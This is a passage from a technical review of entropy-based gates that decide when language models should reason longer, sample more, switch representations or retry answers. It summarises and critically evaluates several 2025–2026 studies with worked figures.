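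The ideal threshold follows from these quantities. If deeper inference makes a calibrated system right 90 per cent of the time on every question, then with u = 1 and c = 0.1 it is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 80 per cent, or entropy is above 0.72 bits. Doubling c alone raises the entropy threshold to 0.88 bits, while raising only the value of a right answer, u, from 1 to 10 lowers it to 0.50 bits. A system that uses one threshold for both trivia and medical questions will therefore compute too much on the trivia or too little on the medical questions.

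The gain from deeper inference is the hardest part of this decision to check without running it. The questions with the highest entropy may be too hard for the deeper pass as well. The best rule would then select questions with mid-range entropy, which a single threshold can't do.

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested this kind of gate on language models that answer questions about audio recordings. Where longer reasoning helped, using it only on uncertain questions was about as accurate as using it on every question, or more accurate, and took 24 to 64 per cent of the tokens. On one benchmark, longer reasoning made all three models much less accurate, and the gate did no better than answering directly.

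### Predicting the benefit directly

A designer can instead train a gate to predict how much deeper inference would help, but the prediction itself must take little computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same solution using more computation. An intermediate amount of metareasoning can still do better than either.

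He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, built such a gate, called IDPR, for mathematics questions.

1. A model with 7 billion parameters gives a bare answer, about five tokens long.
2. A small trained controller reads the question, the answer and some measurements, including the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It predicts the gain in quality from calling a slower reasoning model, ΔQ, and the cost of the call, C.
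3. It computes a score, S = ΔQ − λC, where λ sets how heavily cost counts. If S reaches a threshold, the slow model answers the question. Otherwise the first answer stands.

For training, He and Feng ran both models on the same questions to measure how much the slow model helped on each. They then tested IDPR on 5,000 new questions, half school arithmetic and half harder problems. IDPR sent 410 of these to the slow model, and they compared its choices with other ways of choosing 410 questions. The counts in the table are calculated from the accuracies they report and the share of slow-model calls that corrected a wrong answer.

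| How the system chose questions for the slow model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen | 0 | 0 | 47.90 |
| At random | 55 | 112 | 46.76 |
| Lowest average log-probability | 87 | 71 | 48.22 |
| Smallest gap between the top two tokens | 47 | 50 | 47.84 |
| IDPR | 111 | 60 | 48.92 |

The random choice shows that the slow model was less accurate than the fast one on average, so a gate had to identify the problems where the slow model did better. IDPR did so more successfully than the two uncertainty signals, but its advantage came from the harder problems. On school arithmetic, accuracy was 61.04 per cent with log-probability and 60.96 with IDPR. On the harder problems, log-probability lowered accuracy from 35.60 to 35.40 per cent, while IDPR raised it to 36.88.

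IDPR raised the average number of tokens per question from 5 to 519, or about 50,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. He and Feng also calculated a utility that subtracts a penalty for token use. IDPR scored 0.473 and the fast model alone scored 0.479, so by this measure the slow calls were not worth the extra tokens.

AURA, from *Learning When to Think* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is a gate for document search that decides when a language model should stop reasoning about a query. The model reasons one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the system turns the query and the reasoning so far into an embedding, which it can compare with the embeddings of documents. In training, the researchers know which document is relevant, so they can score each embedding by its similarity to that document minus its average similarity to the three closest irrelevant ones. A small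 network learns to predict which of a query's embeddings score higher. In use, the system stops after the first sentence that fails to improve the predicted score and searches with the best embedding so far.

Luo and colleagues tested AURA on a benchmark of queries that need reasoning, scoring the ranking of the top ten results out of 100. AURA stopped after 2.8 sentences on average and scored 34.7, while reasoning to the end took 9.5 sentences and scored 33.0. A rule based on token entropy scored 32.8 after 3.2 sentences, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold and whether it stopped at high or low entropy. Stopping at a random sentence scored 32.3, and always stopping at the best sentence, which requires knowing the relevant documents, scored 35.0. AURA also cut the time per query from 4.6 to 0.76 seconds, and its predictor added only about a millisecond.

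Token entropy did poorly here because it measures uncertainty about the next word, not how well a query separates relevant documents from the rest. For a query about insects and LED lights, the early reasoning identified the distinction that set the relevant documents apart. Later sentences added correct background on evolution and ecology, which made the query more general and moved it closer to irrelevant documents. AURA's rule has no term for the amount of computation. It saves time because extra reasoning often makes the search worse, and it would need such a term wherever extra reasoning brings small but steady gains.

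Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026), in *AERA*, trained a gate to decide whether a model should sample more answers to a question. The model starts with 4 answers and can increase the total to 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and a fixed rule picks the final answer from those sampled so far. The researchers first looked at how the chosen answer changed on 198 hard science questions. Over 792 steps from one sample size to the next, 42 wrong answers became right and 14 right answers became wrong. In 7 of those 14 cases entropy fell, meaning the model became more certain as its answer went from right to wrong.

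AERA's training target is the gain in correctness minus 0.1 times the cost as a share of the maximum. Correctness is 0 or 1, so the cost penalty, which is at most 0.1, can never outweigh a correction. The target therefore reduces to whether the answer is wrong now and will be right at some later stage. Cost affects the gate's decisions only through the threshold.

On the science questions, AERA averaged 34 answers per question and got 38.4 per cent right, against 38.7 per cent with all 128 answers. Stopping once the leading answer was statistically secure got 39.0 per cent right with 82 answers. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, they found no clear difference in accuracy. AERA got 69 per cent right, against 37 per cent, on the 16 questions where a right answer later became wrong, but the researchers could identify those questions only in hindsight.

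### Setting the threshold

If a score measured the value of computation exactly, the threshold would be zero. Real scores are approximate, so designers choose a threshold in other ways.

The simplest threshold is a fixed entropy value, but it doesn't transfer well between models. ERGO's thresholds, for example, differed tenfold. A percentile threshold instead fixes the share of inputs that trigger deeper inference, which makes the amount of extra computation predictable. But if the system recalculates the percentile for each batch, it sends the same share to deeper inference however easy or hard the batch is.

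A network can also learn whether to continue computing. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the value of computation to a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. The network can refine each prediction up to four times. Because it can't measure how much a refinement would improve the final decision, a small added component learns to predict how much the refinement would reduce the prediction error. The network still needs a threshold, and it continues while the predicted reduction exceeds it.

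The most direct method is to try many thresholds on a calibration set, a group of examples with known answers. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that used the least computation while keeping accuracy within two points of the accuracy from sampling all 128 answers. If no threshold qualifies, they keep the full computation. He and Feng chose the most accurate threshold among those that stayed within a limit on slow calls.

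Lowering the threshold sends more inputs to deeper inference, which uses more compute. Accuracy rises only if deeper inference corrects more of the added answers than it makes wrong. He and Feng compared their tuned threshold with a stricter one that sent 105 of the 5,000 questions to the slow model. With the stricter threshold, the slow model corrected 29 answers and made 14 correct ones wrong, using 144 tokens per question. With the tuned threshold, it corrected 111 and made 60 wrong, using 519 tokens per question. About 27 per cent of calls to the slow model corrected an answer in both cases, so the extra calls were still useful. But because the slow model was worse on average, accuracy would eventually fall if the threshold kept dropping.

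A threshold can also perform better on the calibration set than on new questions. Wang and colleagues chose one using 50 school arithmetic questions, on which AERA was 0.65 percentage points more accurate than sampling 128 answers. On 300 new questions it was 0.41 points less accurate (92.6 per cent against 93.0), though it used 96 per cent fewer tokens. Always stopping at four answers was 92.5 per cent accurate. The gate stopped at four on 283 of the 300 questions, so the reduction in tokens came almost entirely from questions that needed little computation. On the hard science questions, a similar test failed to meet the accuracy requirement, and gates trained on one dataset did not work reliably on others.

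### An argument for stopping early when uncertain

An entropy gate triggers more computation when the model is uncertain about its output. Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that an agent should instead stop after a few pieces of evidence if it doesn't know how reliable its prior beliefs and evidence are, even when further computation uses no resources.

The argument uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses what to do by minimising a quantity called *expected free energy*. In Bogdan's model, the agent receives cues about the world one at a time. It is uncertain about the state of the world and also about its *meta-precision*, a number that describes how reliable its prior and all its cues are. The benefit of the k-th cue is

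ΔG(k) = I(k) − C(k)

I(k) is the information the cue is expected to give about the world. It shrinks as later cues repeat what earlier ones showed. C(k) is the expected increase in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's current and original beliefs about its meta-precision. If the agent starts out unsure enough about its reliability, C(k) eventually exceeds I(k), and the agent should stop. In a numerical check with 30 cues, it was best to stop at the last cue when the variance of the meta-precision was 0.05 and at the fifth when it was 2.0.

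Bogdan links this to *take-the-best*, a rule from the psychology of judgement. A person using it compares two options on the most reliable cue and moves to the next only if that cue favours neither. If each cue outweighs all the less reliable ones combined, Bogdan's agent and take-the-best always make the same choice.

Bogdan proposes estimating this uncertainty partly from how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same prompt, which is answer entropy. High entropy would therefore count towards stopping early in Bogdan's scheme, although it triggers deeper inference in an entropy gate.

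The argument depends on treating C(k) as a cost. An agent would normally benefit from learning how reliable it is, because it could then give poor evidence less weight. The formula counts learning about the world as a benefit and learning about reliability as a cost, yet the two terms have the same sign in Bogdan's own expression for expected free energy. Bogdan acknowledges that the result disappears if the agent maximises expected utility instead. Under Russell and Wefald's definition, cost-free computation that updates beliefs correctly can't make the decision worse in expectation, because the agent can always keep its old answer.

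In the simplest version of the model, where cues are yes-or-no signals, stopping after one cue was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings. In the others, the agent should use either no cues or all of them. Bogdan's main result comes from a second model with continuous quantities, in which early stopping is optimal over a wider range. Applying either model to a language model means treating each reasoning step as a new cue, although a step usually reworks information the language model already has.

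Bogdan tested the prediction on seven language models with 45 questions, 31 of which were designed to have no determinable answer, such as whether a fifth fundamental force would be confirmed by 2035. For these, only the option "cannot be determined" was scored as correct. Each model answered each question five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning for about 15 steps or without a limit.

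On undeterminable questions, models chose "cannot be determined" 77.1 per cent of the time when they answered directly and between 62.1 and 66.5 per cent of the time with reasoning. In the main analysis, which was fixed in advance, Bogdan estimated the drop at 17.3 points (95 per cent interval 7.7 to 25.5). It was nearly 40 points in one mid-sized model, less certain in the two commercial models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. On 14 control questions, which asked for a multiplication or a probability, accuracy fell by less than 2 points with reasoning.

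These results show that reasoning made most of the models less likely to abstain, but not that it made them worse at recognising unanswerable questions, because a model that always chose "cannot be determined" would have scored 100 per cent on the 31 questions. The controls don't settle this, since they had definite numerical answers. The scoring also counts every forecast as an error, even though a forecast that beats chance can be useful. Bogdan had planned to score each question for the uncertainty that the theory depends on, but sorted the questions by type instead, so the experiment didn't test whether that uncertainty caused the drop.

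## Switching to a richer representation inside the network

A system can respond to high entropy by switching to a richer representation of the same input, rather than generating more text or calling a larger model. A representation that takes less compute always leaves something out. For example, a compressed memory loses details of earlier words, and a generated word doesn't record the alternatives that were nearly as likely. High entropy may mean that the missing information matters, but it can also mean that the next word is hard to predict from any representation of the input.

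### How AMOR decides when to look back

AMOR (Adaptive Metacognitive Output Router) is Zheng's entropy gate for sequence models. It combines two ways of handling earlier text. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size, so it loses details as the text grows. In one network with 1.5 billion parameters, the state stays at 26 megabytes however long the text is. Attention keeps a separate record of every earlier position and compares the current position with each one, so it can recover an exact name or number. At 128,000 tokens, the records for three attention layers take up 3.2 gigabytes.

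AMOR processes each token in five steps.

1. The recurrent network reads the token at position t and produces a vector hₜ.
2. The model's output layer turns hₜ into a probability for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. A program computes their normalised entropy Hₜ.
3. The program compares Hₜ with a threshold τ = μ + 0.2σ. Here μ is a running average of the median entropy in each batch of training text, and σ is a running average of the standard deviation. Both stay fixed after training.
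4. The gate gₜ is 1 if Hₜ > τ and 0 otherwise.
5. The vector becomes hₜ + gₜ · α ⊙ aₜ. The result of attending to the earlier positions is aₜ, α holds a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

When gₜ = 0, the vector passes through unchanged. Three such blocks follow the recurrent network, each with its own threshold. The network stores a record of every position, even where the gate stays closed, so later positions can use it.

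This is the design in a later version of the work, which Zheng wrote with Chen Shani. In the first version, from January 2026, the network learned the threshold during training, and Zheng added a term to the training objective that pushed the share of positions where the gate fires towards about 20 per cent. Without it, training would do little to close the gate, because the ordinary objective rewards accurate prediction and doesn't penalise the computation that attention uses. The later version doesn't need such a term, because a threshold tied to the median keeps the share near 40 per cent.

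### Two synthetic tasks

Zheng first tested AMOR with tiny models on artificial sequences. At some positions, the network had to retrieve an earlier item. On the simpler task, mean entropy was 1.98 nats at those positions and 0.89 elsewhere. The recurrent network alone retrieved the right item 68 per cent of the time, and with the gate it did so every time.

The entropy gate found the right positions here, but it fired at 22 per cent of positions when only about 3 per cent needed retrieval, so roughly six of every seven firings were unnecessary. The gate fired at about 30 per cent of positions whether the target was 10 or 20 per cent, so changing the target did little to help. A gate that learned when to fire matched the entropy gate's accuracy while firing at only 1.2 per cent of positions.

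On a harder task, the recurrent network had lost so much information that entropy was high nearly everywhere. The gate fired at 81 per cent of positions, and accuracy was 9.9 per cent. With perfect gating, which turns attention on exactly where the task requires retrieval, accuracy was 37.1 per cent. The entropy signal accounts for that difference, but even perfect gating failed on most retrievals. AMOR's attention uses the vectors that the recurrent network produced at earlier positions, not the original tokens, so it can't recover information that those vectors had already lost.

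These experiments also measured no time savings, because the program computed attention at every position and then masked the results where the gate was closed.

### AMOR on ordinary text

Zheng and Shani trained much larger versions, with 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on educational web pages. They built AMOR on two recurrent designs, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, and compared it with plain recurrent networks and with hybrids that use attention in fixed layers at every position. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest models. The first row is the average of the scores on six tasks. The models trained on stretches of 3,072 tokens, so the last row tests them on longer text than they had seen.

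| Test | Mamba2 alone | Mamba2, AMOR | Mamba2, fixed layers | DeltaNet alone | DeltaNet, AMOR | DeltaNet, fixed layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving facts from a passage | 22.2 | 27.1 | 34.0 | 23.2 | 30.0 | 36.9 |
| Number hidden in essays, 2,048 tokens | 38.4 | 99.6 | 100 | 17.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Passkey in repetitive text, 4,096 tokens | 60.4 | 44.4 | 68.6 | 60.8 | 48.0 | 67.8 |

Attention gave AMOR access to details that the recurrent state had lost, most clearly with the hidden number. But the fixed-layer hybrids scored about 7 points higher on fact retrieval, and AMOR did worse than the recurrent network alone on the longer passkey test. At every size, one of the two AMOR models had the highest average on eight tests of common-sense reasoning, though by small margins. At 1.5 billion parameters, the better AMOR model scored 45.8 per cent, against 45.3 for the next best design.

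It is less clear that entropy chose the right moments. When Zheng and Shani switched off attention in the trained Mamba2 version, its average on three retrieval tasks fell from 30.4 to 9.0 per cent. A Mamba2 network trained without attention scored 22.6 per cent, so the gated network had come to depend on attention for things that a recurrent network can learn to do alone. Replacing the entropy signal with a random, untrained one gave 9.8 per cent. They didn't match the random gate's firing rate to AMOR's, so the drop could come from bad timing or from too little attention. The best comparison is among the 440-million-parameter models, where they also trained a version with attention always on. A gated version with a similar layout used less attention but was not much more accurate. Its common-sense average was the same on Mamba2 (38.9 per cent) and 0.4 points higher on Gated DeltaNet.

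A sentence describing the Eiffel Tower as a lattice tower on the Champ de Mars in Paris illustrates one reason. The gate fires on "lattice" and "Champ", which are hard to predict, and stays closed on "Paris". The word "lattice" doesn't appear earlier in the sentence, so there is little to look up.

The frozen threshold also transfers badly to other kinds of text. The gate fired at 37 to 43 per cent of positions on web pages like those in the training data, 64 to 69 per cent on old books and 97 to 99 per cent on computer code. On code, as in the harder synthetic task, entropy was high nearly everywhere, so the gate could not distinguish between positions and AMOR used attention almost all the time.

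### What an entropy gate costs inside the network

The entropy of a model's final prediction is almost free, but AMOR has to compute the output probabilities three more times, once for each block, and a large vocabulary makes that expensive. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and f the share of positions where the gate fires, then skipping attention saves more multiplications than the gate adds only when the text is longer than

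L = V / (2(1 − f))

With 128,256 tokens and a firing rate of 40 per cent, that is 106,880 tokens. In practice, the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba2 version took 0.26 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt, twice as long as either the recurrent network alone or the hybrid with attention in a few fixed layers.

Zheng and Shani therefore trained small networks to predict the entropy from hₜ, with about 250 times fewer multiplications. Probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's activations use the same approach. Reading time fell to 0.14 seconds, and average scores changed by at most 0.13 points. On texts of 128,000 tokens, AMOR then took 33.7 milliseconds to produce each new token, against 39.4 for the fixed-layer hybrid. At 8,000 tokens it was slower, at 18.8 milliseconds against 16.6.

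The entropy that AMOR uses is also quite different from uncertainty about the final prediction. In the largest Mamba2 version, the median normalised entropy at the first gate was 0.93, close to the maximum of 1, and the threshold was 0.94. But the finished model predicts web text with an average surprisal of about 2.6 nats, which would correspond to a normalised entropy of about 0.22 if the model were calibrated. The gate uses entropy mainly to rank positions against one another. The median also varies with model size and was 0.71 in the smallest Mamba2 version, so thresholds don't transfer between sizes even though the entropy is normalised by vocabulary size.

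### Entropy at different depths

The *logit lens* applies a model's output layer to the internal vector at any layer, which lets researchers follow entropy as the network processes a token. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) used it in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. Before this training, entropy in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, whereas afterwards it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20.

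They then looked for the same pattern among the answers of a single untrained model, which answered each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times. For each token, they found the first layer they checked where entropy was at most 0.25 nats, and averaged this *collapse depth* over the answer. Of the answers with the earliest collapse, 17 per cent were correct, compared with 41 per cent of those with the latest. Early-exit methods stop computing when entropy is low at an early layer, but here early certainty went with more mistakes.

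Collapse depth is too weakly related to correctness for a gate to use alone. Collapse came later for a correct answer than for a wrong one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Meng and colleagues instead used collapse depth to choose between answers of similar probability, repeating the comparison many times as the model revised parts of its text. This raised accuracy from 74.8 to 76.7 per cent on the 500 mathematics problems, and from 38.9 to 42.6 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Picking the answer with the lowest entropy at the final layer scored 68.7 per cent on the mathematics problems, almost the same as picking the most probable answer (68.4 per cent).

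The choice of layers mattered more than their number. Measuring at four layers near the output gave 76.6 per cent, while measuring at four layers closer to the input gave 72.8, which was worse than ignoring collapse depth. Similarly, when Zheng and Shani moved AMOR's gates from the end of the network to the middle, the common-sense average fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points in three of four tests and didn't change in the fourth.

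*FlashMem* (2026) uses the entropy of the attention weights as its signal instead. When the weights are spread over many earlier positions, their entropy is high, and the system builds a compact internal memory from vectors it has already computed. It first has to discount *attention sinks*, positions that draw a large share of the weight regardless of the text. Otherwise, the entropy would look low even when the remaining weight was widely scattered.

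### Reasoning without choosing a word

When a model writes a chain of thought, it feeds each chosen token back in as the next input. Suppose it gives 60 per cent to "multiply" and 40 per cent to "divide", then picks "multiply". The next step receives only that word, with no direct record that "divide" was a close second. *SwiReasoning* (2025) describes this as collapsing the full distribution to a single choice. *Latent reasoning* avoids the choice by passing a vector to the next step instead of a word.

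DyLaR (Dynamic Latent Reasoning) uses entropy to switch between the two. Lv, Wang and colleagues designed it to work on existing models without further training (*Beyond Tokens*, 2026).

1. At each step of the reasoning, the system computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities. If it is below 0.1, the model writes a token as usual.
2. Otherwise, the system averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the result lies between "multiply" and "divide", closer to "multiply".
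3. It subtracts this average from the model's internal vector. The remainder is information that no mixture of tokens has captured so far.
4. It passes the remainder through the output layer to get another weighted average, and repeats the subtraction once more. It adds these averages to the first one with decreasing weights, and the sum becomes the next input.

The final answer always consists of ordinary tokens. The threshold is low enough that, with two candidate tokens, latent reasoning starts once the less likely one reaches a probability of between 1 and 2 per cent.

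The richer input thus holds the rejected alternatives and some of the other information in the internal vector, but it has to be in a form the model can use. When Lv and colleagues fed the internal vector straight back in, accuracy fell to zero because the model had never learned to use such inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent and shows what the parts of DyLaR contributed in Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

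| Version | 500 mathematics problems | Trivia questions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 68.0 | 28.4 |
| Weighted average without the remainder | 68.3 | 29.6 |
| Latent reasoning at every step | 69.2 | 32.1 |
| Full DyLaR with entropy switch | 70.4 | 36.1 |

On trivia, the switch accounts for 4 of the nearly 8 points gained, which is good evidence that latent steps hurt where the next word is clear. On mathematics, it adds only about six correct answers out of 500. DyLaR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 48.2 to 53.2 per cent over four knowledge benchmarks, and from 77.6 to 79.3 per cent over four science and mathematics benchmarks. It also shortened the text by 9 per cent on the first group and 15 per cent on the second, but Lv and colleagues counted tokens only in correct solutions, so the counts cover different questions for each method. Each latent step needs extra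 passes through the output layer, and average running time rose by about 5 per cent.

Two other studies measured entropy during latent reasoning. In one example from *Lapras* (2026), a method for models that analyse time series, the model took six latent steps, each with an entropy of about 4.5 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 22 equally likely tokens. The model settled on a single token only when it began its answer. *LaTER* (2026) reports that average entropy tends to rise during latent reasoning on competition mathematics, whereas in written text it often starts high in a sentence and falls as the words constrain what can follow.

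Latent steps keep several options open, so a system that waits for entropy to fall before it switches back to writing could stay in latent mode for a long time. *LaTER* also checks whether the model is close to producing the token that ends its reasoning. *SwiReasoning* follows the trend in entropy over blocks of reasoning and limits the number of switches.

### Searching from an uncertain word

PREGU (Partial Reasoning Guided by Uncertainty) starts a search where entropy is high. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an extension of Soft Reasoning, an earlier method that searches only from the start of the answer.

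The model begins five chains of reasoning. After a minimum length, each stops at the first token where the entropy, measured over the 50 most probable tokens, reaches 3 bits, the entropy of eight equally likely tokens. The text up to that point becomes a new prompt. The system then adds small random changes to the embedding of the next token and lets the model finish the answer from each changed vector. It scores each answer by combining the model's own judgement of whether the answer is correct with a measure of the text's coherence. An optimisation method uses the scores to choose further changes, and the system selects the highest-scoring answer.

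An embedding can take values between and beyond those of actual words, so the search can reach continuations that no choice of first word would produce. This gives the search more candidate answers to choose from but, unlike AMOR's attention, does not recover input information that the network has lost. The search's usefulness depends on whether the model can identify a correct answer among those it generates.

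With Llama-3-8B, PREGU was more accurate than Soft Reasoning on school arithmetic (82.6 against 79.4 per cent) and on a harder version (35.2 against 28.2), but less accurate on a third set of word problems (87.4 against 88.2). With Mistral-7B, it was more accurate on all four benchmarks, by 2 to 7 points. Much of the improvement could come from extra computation, because PREGU runs a separate search from each of its five partial answers. Da Luz and colleagues did not measure how much computation it used. They also didn't try stopping at random tokens, which would show whether using entropy to choose where to search helps.

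The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "For", "Given" and "Since". Like "wait" and "check" in other reasoning models, they mark places where the text could change direction. A chain that stops at the first such word may end well before the step that contains the mistake.

### Keeping several hypotheses

The designs so far use the richer representation to restore earlier text or keep alternatives for the next word. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino et al., 2025) proposes keeping hypotheses about what kind of sequence the model is reading. An ideal predictor would make a separate prediction under each hypothesis and average them, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Ordinary models have to do all of this with the same fixed amount of computation for every token.

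Gagnon and colleagues built 12,288 artificial sources of symbols, each a *hidden Markov model*, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol from each. A program can calculate the best possible prediction for these sources exactly, so a network's predictions can be measured against it. They trained four transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, with 1.1 to 25 million parameters. All four were close to the best possible prediction for the first few symbols, did worst soon afterwards, when many sources still fitted what they had seen, and improved as the sequence narrowed the options. Larger models came closer to the best possible prediction, but the early peak in error remained at every size, and training on more short sequences did not remove it.

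Their alternative splits the work between two networks. The first reads the sequence so far and samples possible sources, each represented by a vector. The second predicts the next symbol given one of those vectors, and a program averages the predictions:

p(next symbol) ≈ (1/S) · [p(next symbol | θ₁) + … + p(next symbol | θₛ)]

Here θ₁ to θₛ are the S sampled hypotheses. More samples take more computation and bring the result closer to the perfect prediction. With five samples, the 1.1-million-parameter model did about as well as an ordinary model with 6.3 million. That comparison leaves out the sampling network, which the researchers deliberately made larger than necessary. For the 25-million-parameter model, the method was worse than ordinary prediction however many samples it used. The researchers suggest that sampling gets harder as the vectors grow, and that a larger model leaves less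 room for improvement.

Gagnon and colleagues did not add a gate, but ambiguity about the source would be the natural trigger for drawing more samples. Next-token entropy is a poor measure of that ambiguity. Once it is clear from the sequence that the source emits two symbols at random with equal probability, the next symbol still has an entropy of 1 bit, although the source is already known. Entropy can also be low while the source is still ambiguous. After "2, 3", both the prime numbers and the Fibonacci sequence continue with 5, so a model that gave each rule a probability of one half would be certain of the next number but have 1 bit of uncertainty about the rule. It would become uncertain about the next number only after the 5, when one rule gives 7 and the other gives 8.

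## Triggering a second attempt, a branch or a larger model

Gates can also be added to a trained language model using only its output probabilities. Some check a draft answer to determine whether the model should try again. Others track entropy token by token during generation and, when it is high, start several continuations or call a larger model.

Both designs add computation, and a second attempt may help whichever questions receive it, so a rise in accuracy does not show that the gate chose well. A fairer test compares the gate with a system that picks the same number of questions at random. Suppose a model gets a share A₀ of questions right at the first attempt, and a share A₁ when it tries every question twice and keeps the second answer. If it retries a random share r of the questions, its expected accuracy is

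A₀ + r · (A₁ − A₀)

because a random selection gains as much per question as the whole set. He and Feng included random selection when they tested IDPR, and Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with resets at random times. The three studies of draft answers below did not, but two of them retried every question, which is enough to calculate the missing figure.

### Asking an uncertain question again

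*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) reports the largest gain. It tested the open model DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option exam questions in 14 subjects.

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. A program reads the probabilities of the ten option letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy.
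3. If the entropy is above one threshold, or the highest probability is below another, the model receives the question again. The new prompt includes its first answer and an instruction to discard that answer, because it had high entropy, and to work the problem out from first principles. Nothing in the prompt reveals whether the first answer was right.
4. The second answer replaces the first.

The gate retried 7,347 questions, or 61 per cent. Accuracy on those questions rose from 42.6 to 80.8 per cent, a net gain of 2,805 right answers, and overall accuracy rose from 60.7 to 84.0 per cent. Retrying the other 4,685 questions as well added only about 38 right answers, bringing overall accuracy to 84.4 per cent. By the formula above, retrying a random 61 per cent of questions would have given an overall accuracy of about 75 per cent, so the gate's choice of questions added about nine points.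 Sun counts calls to the model, not tokens, so the comparison treats every retry as using the same amount of compute, but an uncertain question may need a longer answer than an easy one.

Sun's exact thresholds are unclear, but the choice had little effect on accuracy. Sun gives them as 0.8 nats of entropy and a top probability of 0.6. But in a test of 16 pairs of thresholds, every pair with a top probability of 0.6 retried 76 per cent of the questions, including those with 0.7 and 0.9 nats. The pair 1.3 nats and 0.4, which Sun names as the main setting elsewhere in the paper, does retry 61 per cent. Across all 16 pairs, accuracy stayed between 83.7 and 84.3 per cent. Ten of the pairs retried the same share of questions, yet their accuracy varied by 0.2 points. The 0.3-point lead from retrying everything is therefore not much larger than the variation between runs.

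A more serious doubt concerns the first attempt, which was surprisingly poor in some subjects. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 14 per cent of history questions and 16 per cent of law questions right, when guessing would get 10 per cent. Llama-3-70B, an older and much smaller model, scores 57 and 40 per cent in the reference results that Sun reproduces. On the second attempt, DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 75 and 66 per cent. First-attempt scores this close to chance suggest that something went wrong, such as a problem with the answer format, and that the second attempt repaired it. The gate retried at least 98 per cent of the questions in each subject, so it was hardly selecting. History and law make up 12 per cent of the questions but 28 per cent of the total gain.

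The gate raised accuracy much less where the first attempt was good. In engineering, it retried 59 per cent of the questions and raised accuracy from 75.4 to 80.1 per cent. In a category of miscellaneous questions, 308 retries added one right answer. On the original MMLU, an easier set of 14,042 four-option questions, accuracy rose from 91.13 to 91.18 per cent.

The results for other models are also smaller. Sun did not retry every question with these models, so the result of random selection can't be calculated, but the figures show how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. The table's accuracies for questions below the threshold are calculated from the others.

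| Model | Share retried | First-attempt accuracy, uncertain questions | First-attempt accuracy, other questions | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 21% | 32% | 88% | 76.0% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58% | 73% | 80% | 76.4% → 77.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 78% | 88% | 81.4% → 82.6% |

High entropy was a strong sign of a wrong answer for the reasoning version of DeepSeek but a weak one for the two Qwen models, where most retries went to questions the models had already answered correctly. Sun suggests that the questions may have been in the Qwen models' training data, or that these models may have little room left to improve.

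Sun also tested whether the wording of the second prompt explains the gain by giving the model the same instruction on its first attempt, without an earlier answer. The model did worse than with the ordinary prompt, and Sun concludes that the gain depends on a real first attempt. But the instruction referred to a previous output that did not exist, which may have confused the model. A plain request to reason step by step would have been a better control. Sun also did not test the second prompt without the first answer, so how much that answer contributes is unknown.

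### When a second attempt does more harm than good

A second attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the second attempt corrects, and l the share of right answers that it loses. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) · c − a · l

and it is positive when a is below c/(c + l). A gate can therefore help in two ways. It can pick out answers that are more likely to be wrong, which lowers a, or it can pick out questions on which the second attempt works better, which changes c and l.

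d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide the data to tell these apart. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They tested it at 20 stages of training and at four settings for the randomness of its output, with eight answers per problem each time. For every answer, they then queried the model again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

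On 500 mathematics problems, which gave 320,000 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong, about 23 per cent of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On crosswords, the second attempt corrected 5,380 answers and made 5,004 right ones wrong, and accuracy rose only from 9.7 to 10.2 per cent. The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles on either attempt.

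The next table applies the formula to the mathematics results, which include two larger models, and to the questions that Sun's gate retried.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | A second attempt helps if first accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (Sun) | 69% | 3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro) | 34% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro) | 23% | 23% | 51% |
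| Llama 3.1-8B (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro) | 22% | 37% | 37% |

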